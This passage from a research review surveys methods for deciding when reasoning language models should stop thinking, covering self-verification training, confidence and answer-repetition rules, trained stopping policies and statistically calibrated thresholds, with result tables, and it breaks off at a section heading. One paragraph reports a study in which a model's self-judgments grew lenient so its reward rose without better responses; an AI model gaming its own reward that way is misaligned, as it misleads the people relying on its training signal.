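Chen, Lin and Wang's Self-Verifying Refinement (SVR) trains the stopping decision more directly. In each round, the model writes a solution, a verdict on whether it is correct, and a confidence between 0 and 1. At inference, the process stops when the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85, or after ten rounds.

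During training, every run lasts three rounds, whatever the verdict. The reward is higher for correct solutions, successful repairs, right answers that the model leaves unchanged, and accurate confidence. It is lower when the model calls a wrong answer correct, and this penalty grows with the model's stated confidence. The correct answers are used to compute the reward but never appear in the model's prompt.

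| Qwen3.5-2B, average over seven mathematics tests | Accuracy | Rounds or attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 42.0% | 1 |
| SVR model, best fixed number of rounds | 45.0% | The same for every question |
| Separately trained model, told its score after each round | 51.9% | 10 |
| SVR model, stopping by its own verdict | 56.3% | 2.99 on average |
| Vote over independent attempts | 56.4% | 10 |

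The SVR model scored 11 points higher when it used its own verdict to decide when to stop than it did with the best fixed number of rounds. The model that received its score after each round did worse than SVR, but it had to continue for all ten rounds even after reaching a right answer. Voting was as accurate as SVR but used about twice as many tokens.

The model still stopped early with a wrong answer on 29.9% of all questions, which is roughly a third of its early stops and most of its errors. On GSM8K it returned the right answer 81.3% of the time, so it closed less than half of the gap between 73.6% and 92.5%. The threshold of 0.85 was also the best of the ten that Chen and colleagues tried on the test questions, so accuracy on new questions might be lower.

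SVR helped most on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, where accuracy rose from 52.9% to 83.9%. A proposed solution takes one line of arithmetic to check. On GSM8K, where a check has to start from the wording of the problem, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points. The difference fits the idea that self-checking works when checking is easy, although the Countdown model also trained on nearly seven times as many problems.

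### Where training had no outside signal

DeepSeekMath-V2, S2R and SVR can check their own work without an outside signal because they learned from one during training. Experts scored proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2, and answer keys supplied the rewards for S2R and SVR. It is still unclear how well this ability carries over to subjects where nobody provided scores or answers.

Ma and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained model on questions outside mathematics. On StrategyQA it rejected 72% of wrong answers, close to its rate in mathematics. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary language, it rejected only 29%, slightly fewer than before reinforcement learning. The training made the model's answers more accurate on both tests, even though it didn't improve error detection on FOLIO. Ma and colleagues conclude that better error detection may require training on answers from the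 new subject.

When a model's training reward comes from its own judgments of its responses, those judgments can also become too lenient. This happened in Cohere's *Soft-SVeRL*, a study of training models to follow instructions. The leniency raised the reward without a matching improvement in the responses, and the researchers had to add safeguards to prevent this.

Shao and colleagues went further with automatic labels, but they started from a verifier that experts had already helped to train. In the last two cycles of training, no person scored the new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and further checks tested whether the flaws it reported were real. A confirmed flaw lowered the proof's score, and a proof with no confirmed flaws received a 1. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgments on contest problems. But a flawed proof also receives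 a 1 if every analysis misses the flaw, and the next verifier is then trained to accept it.

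## How can a stopping decision be learned or approximated?

A stopping rule should stop a model when more reasoning is not expected to improve its answer enough to justify the extra tokens. This is an optimal stopping problem. Solving it exactly requires probabilities that no working system has, so published rules rely on substitutes such as repeated answers, the model's confidence or patterns learned from earlier reasoning chains.

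### Working backwards from the last step

To weigh accuracy against tokens, someone has to set a price. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, give each stopping point a value:

value of stopping = stop-now accuracy − λ × tokens used so far

Here λ is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify one more token. If λ is 0.0001, then using 400 more tokens is justified only if it raises accuracy by at least 4 percentage points. The best rule stops when the value of answering now is at least as high as the value of continuing. The value of continuing is the expected value after the next step, assuming the best choices from then on, minus λ times the number of tokens in that step. This relation is called the Bellman equation, and it can be solved by working backward from the last possible step.

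Suppose a model's current answer is 60% likely to be right, and the model can write up to two more paragraphs of 400 tokens each. The first paragraph is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well, the answer becomes 90% likely to be right, and a second paragraph would raise that to 92%. If it goes badly, the probability falls to 30%, and a second paragraph would raise it to 50%. The table omits the tokens already spent because they are the same whether the model stops or continues.

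| Point in the chain (illustrative) | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a good first paragraph | 90 | 92 − 4 = 88 | Stop |
| After a bad first paragraph | 30 | 50 − 4 = 46 | Continue |
| Before the first paragraph | 60 | (90 + 46) ÷ 2 − 4 = 64 | Continue |

A rule that looked only one paragraph ahead would stop immediately, because the first paragraph subtracts 4 points and leaves the average accuracy at 60%. The paragraph is still worth writing because it shows whether the second one is needed. If the penalty were doubled, continuing would be worth only 58 points, and the model should answer immediately. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, note that stopping at the first step whose gain is smaller than its penalty is optimal if the gains never increase from one step to the next, but in this example they do increase.

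Many published rules are simpler and stop once estimated stop-now accuracy passes a fixed threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that such a rule can lose almost all of the available value, even if the estimate is exact. Their proof uses two equally common kinds of chain with the same stop-now accuracy, for example 1%. The first kind is about to reach the right answer with almost no more tokens. The second would use 98 points' worth of tokens and still be wrong. The best rule continues the first kind and stops the second, for an average value of about 50 points. A threshold rule can't distinguish them, so it gets about 1 point whether it stops both or continues both. Real chains are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows why an estimate of the current answer's accuracy isn't enough to decide when to stop.

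In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in a system's eventual decision minus the loss from the time the computation takes. Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016) added a halting unit to a neural network so that it could learn how many internal steps to take on each input, and penalized each step during training. PonderNet (2021) learns a probability of stopping at each step, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of stopping times close to a preset one. Salla and Stepputtis recently applied the same approach to tasks such as robot control. Their system used an average of 3.3 of its eight allowed steps, and earned more reward than the best fixed number of steps on seven of twelve tasks and less on four.

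### Stopping when the answer repeats

The simplest substitute for a correctness signal is a provisional answer that stops changing. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) asked the model for a provisional answer after every sentence and stopped once a set number of consecutive answers matched. They trained a second rule, Learn-to-Stop, on the model's internal activations. The table shows results for both rules on a 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model.

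| Test | Full chain, accuracy | Repeated answers, accuracy | Tokens saved | Learn-to-Stop, accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% | 38.0% | 48% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% | 86.8% | 33% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% | 90.0% | 17% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76% | 30.3% | 18% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% | – | – |

Stopping when the model repeated its answer worked on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning, but failed badly on hard mathematics. Liu and Wang also measured when the model's answer stopped changing. On AIME this was most often about 90% of the way through the chain, so a rule that cut 82% of the tokens must usually have stopped far too early.

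In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) examined why a model's answer can stabilize before its reasoning is finished. In one chain, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the wrong answer, 37, at ten consecutive checks spaced 64 tokens apart. A rule that required three matching answers stopped the chain at 256 tokens, but without the rule, the model reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 chains on MATH-500, the first three matching answers were correct only 50.5% of the time, while 90.7% of the finished chains were correct.

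Many of these early answers exist only because the experimenter asked for one. Mo and colleagues stopped the same chains at the same points and worded the request for an answer in two different ways. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Two people also classified 134 cases in which a rule had stopped on a wrong answer. In 56.7% of cases the model had not yet settled on an answer, and in another 18.7% the format of the request had caused the mistake.

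Requiring more agreement helps mainly because the rule then stops less often. With 12 matching answers in a row, the rule saved 32% of the tokens, but about one stop in nine (216 cases) returned an answer that the model would later have changed. The model would have corrected a mistake in 155 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only 16. With 30 matching answers, 7.2% of stops still came too early, and the saving fell to 8%. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met any of the three combined targets for accuracy and savings that they had set beforehand. *VERS* (2026) also found that stopping after four matching answers in a row was less accurate than letting the model continue from the same text.

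In the remaining 24.6% of the wrong stops, the model had truly settled on a wrong answer. Rewording the request won't expose such a mistake, because the model gives the same answer every time. If it would have kept that answer to the end, stopping early saves tokens without lowering accuracy compared with the full chain. But the user receives a wrong answer that looks as stable as a right one.

Comparing answers also works only when they are short. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a provisional answer to a programming task takes about 600 tokens on average, and the first few tokens are usually a template that contains little information about the solution.

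### Stopping when the model is confident

A rule can use the probabilities that the model assigns to one answer instead of comparing answers. DEER, a widely used method from 2025, has the model write a trial answer when the reasoning changes direction, often at a word such as "Wait". *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes DEER's confidence score as the average probability of the tokens in that answer. If the model wrote 109 as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the score would be 0.98. DEER stops the reasoning if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, it deletes the trial answer and lets the reasoning continue.

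Other methods use entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the possibilities. Two answers at 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99% to 1% has 0.08 bits. One rule described in *The Zero-Step Thinking* averages the entropy over the tokens of the trial answer and stops when the average is low enough. Nguyen and colleagues also classify EAT, a 2026 method, as entropy-based.

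Reports of how well DEER works disagree widely. Mo and colleagues tested many settings of it on the same chains as the agreement rules. At a saving of 28%, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and the best agreement rule lowered it by 6.0. But *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that DEER lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 from 91.4% to 51.2%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with one 8-billion-parameter model, DEER used about 31% more tokens than full reasoning, because the trial answers used more tokens than the early stops saved. All three groups reproduced the method themselves, so the settings and the model seem to matter at least as much as the signal.

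Confidence carries some information about whether an answer is right. In the example chains in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), confidence rises early to a steady, high level when the answer is right, but fluctuates over a longer chain when the answer is wrong. A rule that waits for steady confidence will therefore leave many wrong chains running, which gives the model a chance to correct them.

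The rule fails when a model is steadily confident in a wrong answer. *SanSi* (2026) measured how often this happens in a looped model, which runs the same layers repeatedly on a question instead of writing out its reasoning. On 9.5% of the questions, the model started with a wrong answer and never changed it. Its average confidence in those answers was 0.782, slightly higher than the 0.763 for right answers it reached by changing its answer. Confidence also kept rising after an answer stopped changing, whether the answer was right or wrong. No rule based on confidence or stability did better than a fixed number of loops. A written chain of thought may behave differently, since DEER saved tokens in some tests, but a confidence threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is equally confident in both.

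Low confidence can also be a reason to stop. Some questions leave out information needed to answer them, and more reasoning won't supply it. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* tracks how often phrases such as "cannot determine" or "missing information" appear in a chain and stops when they become frequent. The model can then ask the user for clarification instead of guessing.

### Stopping when the reasoning repeats

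A model that has finished a problem often goes back over the same steps. REFRAIN, the method that Sun and colleagues introduce, looks for this repetition in the text. It stops a chain at the first paragraph that meets three conditions:

- an earlier paragraph has proposed an answer, with words such as "the answer is";
- the current paragraph contains a phrase typical of checking, doubting or changing strategy;
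- its meaning is close to that of an earlier paragraph, as measured by a small language model that turns each paragraph into a list of numbers.

The best closeness threshold depends on the task, so REFRAIN adjusts it while working through a series of questions. For each question, it usually picks a threshold that has done well recently, but sometimes it tries others. It scores each choice by the probability the model gives to its own answer, minus a penalty for length, so it never uses the correct answers.

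On Qwen3-8B, REFRAIN used 39% fewer tokens on MATH-500, while accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.2%. On CommonSenseQA it used 54% fewer, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.0%. The largest accuracy gain was on GPQA, from 53.5% to 60.1%, or 13 more correct answers out of 198. This gain is surprisingly large for a rule without an oracle, since oracle stopping added at most 2.5 points in the mathematics replays by Zhou, Rong and Lin. The tests differ, and part of the gain may also come from REFRAIN's closing prompt, which makes the model state its answer in a fixed, easy-to-grade format.

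REFRAIN can fail in two ways when a model is consistently wrong. If the model repeats a mistaken calculation when it checks its work, the check resembles the original, so REFRAIN stops the reasoning. The threshold can also drift in the wrong direction, because confident wrong answers get the same reward as confident right ones, and shorter chains get more. Similar wording also doesn't always mean repetition. Min and colleagues point out that two steps can be about the same thing while the second still advances the solution.

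PUMA uses a detector trained to distinguish new reasoning steps from repeated ones. When the detector flags a repeated step, PUMA prompts the model for a trial answer. It stops the reasoning if the model's confidence is above 0.98 and the next flagged step produces the same answer with nearly the same confidence. A separate rule ends chains that keep repeating late in the reasoning. Across five models and five tests, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy.

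On a 7-billion-parameter model, PUMA scored 60.2% on average, compared with 58.0% for full chains. Its average fell to 56.1% without the detector and to 53.7% without the confidence check. A wrong answer still passes every check if the model is confident in it and repeats it in the same way.

### How likely the model is to end its own reasoning

The model's own probability for the end-of-thinking token is also a stopping signal. Liu and Wang found that this token is often among the ten most likely at the end of a sentence, but that the model tends to produce "wait", "or" or "but" instead. Directly raising the token's probability gave mixed results. On MATH-500, it reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91% to 68%.

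Huang, Xia and colleagues argue that models can identify good stopping points, but that ordinary sampling hides this because it picks one token at a time and never compares whole chains. Their search instead keeps several unfinished chains and extends each with its most likely next tokens. It then keeps the chains with the highest average log-probability per token, which reflects the probability the model assigns to the whole text so far, adjusted for length.

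One unlikely token hardly changes the average log-probability of a long chain. Suppose the first 99 tokens average −0.20 and the model gives the end-of-thinking token only a 5% chance, a log-probability of −3.0. Ordinary sampling would end the reasoning there only one time in 20, but the average over all 100 tokens falls only to −0.23, so the finished chain still ranks above one that averages −0.30.

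When the search ranked chains by this average, those that had just reached the end-of-thinking token came first, and did so more consistently as the search grew wider. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a search over four chains scored 92% with about 2,200 tokens of reasoning, compared with 84% and 3,100 tokens for ordinary sampling. When the search ranked chains by the probability of their latest token alone, it stopped even earlier, and accuracy fell to 79%.

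SAGE, the practical version, works with whole steps instead of tokens. With two chains, it samples four possible next steps for each, keeps the best two of the eight results, and returns the first chain that ends its reasoning. It no longer needs a separate stopping threshold, because the chains it keeps tend to end with high confidence.

The results show that the model's own probabilities can identify short chains that are more accurate than average. They show less clearly that these probabilities indicate when to stop. SAGE chooses among different lines of reasoning, so some of its gain must come from finding better reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the gain from stopping at a better time. Someone with a single chain can't use the ranking to decide whether to end it. A fluent, confident chain would also rank highly even if it led to a wrong answer.

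Huang, Xia and colleagues trained models on the search's results so that everyday use would not require a search. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes eight solutions to a problem and earns rewards for the correct ones. In their version, SAGE produces two of the eight. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 with 45% fewer tokens, and from 51.9% to 55.3% on AIME 2024 with 43% fewer. The same training without SAGE reached 92.0% on MATH-500 with 17% fewer tokens, and 52.5% on AIME 2024 with 25% fewer. For Qwen3-8B, SAGE training left accuracy about the same and cut token use by 44–54%, depending on the test and the training algorithm.

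### Scoring every stopping point in recorded chains

A trained rule can combine many weak signals. To train one, researchers usually let a model finish its reasoning, then determine what it would have answered after each paragraph or sentence. A classifier learns to predict a property of those answers from the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes. Reading the activations takes very little extra computation and doesn't require a trial answer.

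Learn-to-Stop is a classifier that predicts when a model can stop reasoning. Liu and Wang labelled a point "stop" if the provisional answer there already matched the model's final answer and didn't change afterward, so training needed no answer key. On MATH-500, the 32-billion-parameter model used 17% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by one point, which was much better than waiting for repeated answers. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, used 32% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by five points.

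*TERMINATOR* similarly assigns the label "stop" to every position after the final answer first appears. If only the single best stopping point in a chain of up to 32,000 tokens had that label, a classifier could be almost perfectly accurate by always predicting "continue". Labeling the later positions also means that a rule that misses the first good stopping point can still stop at a later one.

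OS-Pruner learns the stopping decision directly. For about 40,000 mathematics problems, Ehab and colleagues cut off each recorded reasoning chain after each paragraph in turn, forced an answer and compared it with the correct one. This took about four days on four GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model. They then trained a small addition to the model that takes the activations at the end of a paragraph and outputs a probability of stopping there.

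Because every stopping point on a recorded chain has already been graded, the expected value of any set of stopping probabilities on that chain can be calculated exactly. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns 0, minus a penalty for the tokens used. A chain has three paragraphs, its provisional answers after each are wrong, right and right, and the total penalty by the end of each is 2, 4 and 6 points. Stopping after the first, second or third paragraph is then worth −2, 96 or 94 points. If the policy stops after the first paragraph with probability 0.2, after the second with probability 0.5 if it gets that far, and otherwise after the third, the chances of stopping at each are 20%, 40% and 40%, and the expected value is 75.6 points. Training adjusts the probabilities to raise this value, in this case by making the policy less likely to stop after the first paragraph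 and more likely to stop after the second.

This procedure uses the answer key to train the policy, but the policy doesn't simply copy an oracle. An oracle can stop when a provisional answer happens to be right for a single paragraph. The policy receives only the activations, so it can learn to stop at such a point only if similar points in other chains also tend to give right answers.

The table shows some of the results. DRPO-7B is a version of the DeepSeek model that other researchers had already trained to reason briefly.

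| Model and test | Full chain, accuracy | OS-Pruner, accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 77.4% | 78.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 48.0% | 47.1% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 92.3% | 89.4% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 67.5% | 66.0% | 6% |
| DRPO-7B, AIME | 44.4% | 36.9% | 54% |

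OS-Pruner shortened reasoning most where the model produced the most unnecessary reasoning, and it usually didn't cut the hard AIME chains short. The exception is DRPO-7B, which lost 7.5 points. Ehab and colleagues report each method at the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and length. A user who had to choose a setting beforehand might get somewhat worse results.

An ordinary correctness classifier, trained with the same architecture as OS-Pruner, saved fewer tokens. On the DeepSeek model, averaged over the three tests, the classifier saved 11% of the tokens and scored 70.8%, while OS-Pruner saved 24% and scored 71.1%. This supports the argument against fixed thresholds. On GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier was more accurate (83.9% against 82.7%) but saved only 2% of the tokens, while OS-Pruner saved 11%. The classifier's thresholds ranged only from 0.7 to 0.9, so a lower one might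 have narrowed the difference in savings.

The DeepSeek model's 77.4% on MATH-500 is low because the model had to answer immediately after its reasoning, with no further working. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed free answers, the full chains scored higher, but when a chain ended very early, the model often continued reasoning inside its answer. They count this as a failure to stop cleanly. Ending a chain early saves tokens only if the model doesn't generate them in the answer instead.

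### Training the model itself to stop

A separate stopping rule has to monitor the chain from outside, but a model could also learn to propose its own stopping points. In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do this in three stages.

The first method trains a classifier outside the model to predict whether the model's provisional answer will match its own final answer. Its inputs are statistics calculated from the model's token probabilities, such as which answer is leading, how often the lead has changed, and whether confidence is still rising. With a threshold of 0.9, this classifier alone cut the average reasoning chain on medical licensing questions from 2,412 tokens to 549, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.8%. On MATH-500, it halved the number of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

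Next, they inserted stop markers into recorded reasoning chains at points where the provisional answer already matched the final one, and trained the model to write chains with these markers. For chains that ended in a wrong answer, they added a hint containing the correct answer and let the model continue from the hint.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model gave an answer each time it proposed a stop, and the chain ended at the first answer that matched the correct one. Half of the reward was for accuracy, a quarter for stopping early and a quarter for using the markers properly. This is oracle stopping, but only during training. In use, the model proposes a stop and the classifier accepts or rejects it.

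Averaged over two medical tests and two mathematics tests, ESTAR's final system scored 74.2% with 1,290 tokens per question. The same model after ordinary reinforcement learning scored 74.9% with 4,799 tokens, so ESTAR used 73% fewer tokens and scored 0.7 points lower. That token saving is the largest among the trained methods described here. The MATH-500 result, an average length of 635 tokens, needs some caution because Wang and colleagues also built the stop-marker examples from MATH-500, so the model may have been unusually well prepared for that test.

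Min and colleagues used PUMA to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 mathematics problems so that the model could stop early without PUMA's detector or trial answers. They compared three kinds of training: imitating chains that PUMA had shortened, learning to prefer a shortened chain over the full one when both gave the right answer, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short solutions starting from PUMA's candidate stopping points.

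| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | – |
| Imitating PUMA's shortened chains | 66.9% | 19% |
| Imitating chains cut at regular intervals | 54.1% | 28% |
| Preferring PUMA's shortened chains | 64.1% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning with PUMA's stopping points | 67.0% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning with regular stopping points | 63.2% | 37% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 65.8% | −3% |

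The position of the cuts matters a great deal, because a model that imitates chains cut at regular intervals probably learns to answer before it has finished reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.8 points without saving any tokens. PUMA's stopping points added only 1.2 points more, and their main benefit was the 35% saving in tokens. These averages cover three tests, one of which has only 30 problems.

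### What a rule should learn to predict

These methods define a good stopping point differently. The table compares four possible labels for a point in a recorded chain, depending on the answer at that point and the chain's final answer.

| Answer now | Final answer | "The answer now is right" | "The final answer is right" | "Stopping loses nothing" | "The answer now matches the final one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
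| Right | Right | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Right | Wrong | Stop | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| Wrong | Right | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Continue | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue |

Predicting whether the final answer will be right is the worst guide to when to stop because it doesn't account for what the model would answer now, as in the earlier example of two chains with the same forecast.

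A classifier that predicts whether the current answer is right avoids this problem, but it keeps a chain running to the end when the model will never reach the right answer. OS-Pruner uses the same grades, but its objective also includes a penalty for token use, so its policy can learn to stop a chain when more reasoning is unlikely to correct the answer.

"Stopping loses nothing" is the right label for saving tokens without losing accuracy. It also covers chains that would stay wrong if they continued, so a "stop" from a rule based on this label doesn't mean the answer is right. A user who needs to know whether to trust the answer needs a separate estimate of how likely it is to be correct if the model stops now.

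Learn-to-Stop and ESTAR's classifier predict whether the model's current answer matches its final one. If it does, stopping early doesn't affect accuracy. A rule that predicted this perfectly would still continue when the model was about to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so it would be exactly as accurate as the full chain. Researchers can create the training labels without knowing the correct answers, for any question whose answers they can compare.

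The other trained methods need correct answers during training but run without them. OS-Pruner grades every stopping point against an answer key. ESTAR's reinforcement learning checks every proposed stop, and its fine-tuning uses correct answers as hints. Training with SAGE rewards correct solutions, and two of PUMA's three training methods require knowing which answers are right. Even for Learn-to-Stop, Liu and Wang tuned a threshold on separate validation data. Dong and colleagues note that DEER, PUMA and the answer-repetition rules set their thresholds without a statistical bound on the risk.

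A stopping rule trained on questions with an answer key is most useful if it also works on questions without one, and there is some evidence that it can. Wang and colleagues trained ESTAR's classifier on medical and mathematics questions, then applied it with the same threshold to the science questions in GPQA. It saved 56% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 60.1% to 59.5%. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, like the medical questions in the training data. Ehab and colleagues tested OS-Pruner only on mathematics and leave code and scientific reasoning to future work.

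## What guarantees can a stopping rule carry?

A rule that stops once a model is 95% confident won't necessarily be wrong 5% of the time, because the probability a model assigns to its answer often differs from the chance that the answer is right. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) also found that the threshold needed for a given error rate varies substantially from one stopping signal to another. An operator can instead choose an acceptable error rate, then use a calibration set (questions with known answers) to find a threshold that keeps to it.

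### Testing thresholds on questions with known answers

A stopping rule can meet an error limit on calibration questions by luck. Suppose an operator has 200 calibration questions and will accept a rule that makes errors on at most 5% of questions. The operator tries many thresholds and keeps the one that saves the most tokens with no more than ten errors. A rule with a true error rate of 5% has a 58% chance of passing this test, and a slightly worse rule has almost the same chance. With many thresholds to choose from, the operator could easily pick one whose true error rate is above 5%.

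*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) instead treats every threshold as unsafe until there is strong evidence that it is safe. For each threshold, the method calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the true error rate were exactly at the target. It accepts the threshold only if the p-value is small, here at most 5%.

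| Confidence threshold (illustrative) | Errors on 200 questions | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.004% | Accept |
| 0.97 | 2 | 0.2% | Accept |
| 0.95 | 4 | 2.6% | Accept |
| 0.90 | 7 | 21% | Don't accept, and stop testing |
| 0.85 | 9 | – | Not tested |

The operator would use 0.95, the loosest threshold that passed. The 0.90 threshold failed despite a measured error rate of 3.5%, because a rule with a true error rate of 5% would have a measured rate that low about one time in five.

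The operator fixes the order of the tests before looking at the calibration results, usually from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure. The operator can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The operator can therefore test a long list without making each test stricter. Without a fixed order, a standard correction for 101 thresholds would require a p-value below about 0.05% for each, so a threshold with two or more errors in 200 would fail.

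The guarantee specifies a target error rate and a confidence level. With a 5% target and 95% confidence, if many operators each calibrated a rule on their own random sample, at most one in 20 would end up with a rule whose true error rate was above 5%. A rule that makes no errors on the calibration set needs at least 59 questions to pass the test. With 58, it would fail, because a rule with a true error rate of 5% would still have a 5.1% chance of making no errors.

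The method's guarantee holds no matter how good the stopping signal is, but with an uninformative signal the threshold will probably hardly ever stop the model. The method does assume that the calibration questions and the later ones are drawn independently from the same distribution, so a threshold calibrated on school arithmetic has no guarantee on olympiad problems.

### What early exit saves under a 5% limit

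Dong and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to compare two ways of ending a chain of thought early. They count a question as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but early exit answers it wrongly, and the risk they bound is the share of all questions lost. In the ages problem, a rule that stops at 256 tokens loses the question because it returns 112, while the finished chain returns the correct answer, 109.

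The risk includes only questions that full reasoning gets right and early exit gets wrong, so it measures only the harm from stopping. Limiting it also limits the fall in accuracy, which can be smaller than the risk because early exit sometimes gains a question by stopping before the model abandons a right answer. But 5% of all questions can be a larger share of the right answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions, Qwen3-8B gets 61% right with full reasoning, so a 5% limit would let early exit lose about one right answer in 12.

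Dong and colleagues tested two kinds of rule. The simpler is a static budget, which cuts off every chain at the same length and prompts the model for an answer. The other is a learned rule, which prompts the model for provisional answers at up to 14 points. A small classifier then predicts whether stopping now would cause the model to get the question wrong, using eight features that include the model's confidence, how long its answer has stayed the same and how often words such as "wait" appear. For each kind, they found the versions that passed the test at a 5% target with 95% confidence and used the one that needed the least computation. If no version needed less than full reasoning, they let the model finish.

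The comparison covered 15 combinations of four open-weight models and five benchmarks, with 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. Compared with full reasoning, the learned rule saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the static budget saved 20.5%. A single number that ignores what the model has written can therefore achieve most of the learned rule's savings. These averages hide large differences, though.

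| Model and task | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, learned rule | Tokens saved, learned rule | Tokens saved, static budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 96.8% | 93.9% | 50.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 92.2% | 89.7% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 73.0% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 82.3% | 79.6% | 19.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 63.0% | 62.3% | 19.2% | 4.7% |

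The savings on GSM8K have a price. Accuracy falls by only 2.9 points, within the limit, but the number of wrong answers nearly doubles.

The static budget did better on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, largely because of questions that the models get wrong even with full reasoning. These make up 18–41% of the set, depending on the model, and a static budget can cut their reasoning short without losing correct answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the models reach some right answers very late. A static budget has to be long enough for those questions, while the learned rule can stop earlier on the others.

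Dong and colleagues also tested four rules that each use one signal, such as confidence or repeated answers. Certified together as one policy, they saved less than the static budget in 13 of 15 combinations. A signal that is sometimes strong when the answer is wrong needs a strict threshold to meet a 5% target, and such a threshold seldom stops the model. The four rules were simplified versions of published methods, so the result doesn't rank the originals, but it suggests that a new stopping rule should have to beat a well-chosen fixed budget.

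Which kind is better also depends on the operator's target and costs. In eight of the 15 combinations, the better kind changed at least once as the target rose from 5% to 20%. Requesting provisional answers can be expensive. If a provider charges a quarter of the price of new text to resend the unfinished reasoning each time, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints saves nothing on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-32B, while the static budget still saves about 24%. On a self-hosted server that kept the earlier reasoning in memory, response times fell in proportion to the tokens saved.

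Operators can test both kinds of rule on their own calibration questions and use whichever passing rule saves more, so they don't have to predict which kind will do better. This procedure saved 23.7% on average. However, testing both requires a stricter test for each kind, which matters when questions are scarce. On GPQA-Diamond, with 99 calibration questions, the procedure saved only 7.6% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 19.2% for the learned rule alone.

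### When the questions change

Dong and colleagues tested what happens when the main assumption fails by calibrating rules on one benchmark and using them unchanged on another with the same model, for 44 such pairs. On their original benchmarks, the rules lost at most 3.6% of questions on average. On the new benchmarks, the static budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% target in 18 pairs, losing 50.8% and 45.0% of questions, respectively, in their worst cases.

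Most of the failures came from moving a rule to a task that needs longer reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, rules calibrated on GSM8K's word problems lost more than a fifth of the questions on MATH-500. Moving a rule to a task with shorter chains rarely exceeded the limit but wasted tokens. The static budget then saved 6.7% of tokens on average, compared with 24.3% if it had been calibrated for the new task. The learned rule responds to each question separately, but this did not make it safer.

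Repeating the calibration on questions from the new task brought the average loss back under 5% in all 44 pairs, even when the learned rule kept its old classifier. The static budget also recovered its full savings. With only 25 or 50 new questions, no early-exit rule could pass the test, so the system went back to full reasoning. With 200 questions, the static budget saved 19.1% on average, compared with 23.8% with all the available calibration questions.

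An operator first has to notice that the questions have changed. They can't tell from the answers returned to users, because early exit hides what the model would have answered if it had continued. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regular checks in which the model also finishes its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers. They moved rules from one benchmark to another, which is a bigger change than most services would see from week to week. They did not test how to detect gradual change.

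### Calibrating without an answer key, and giving up

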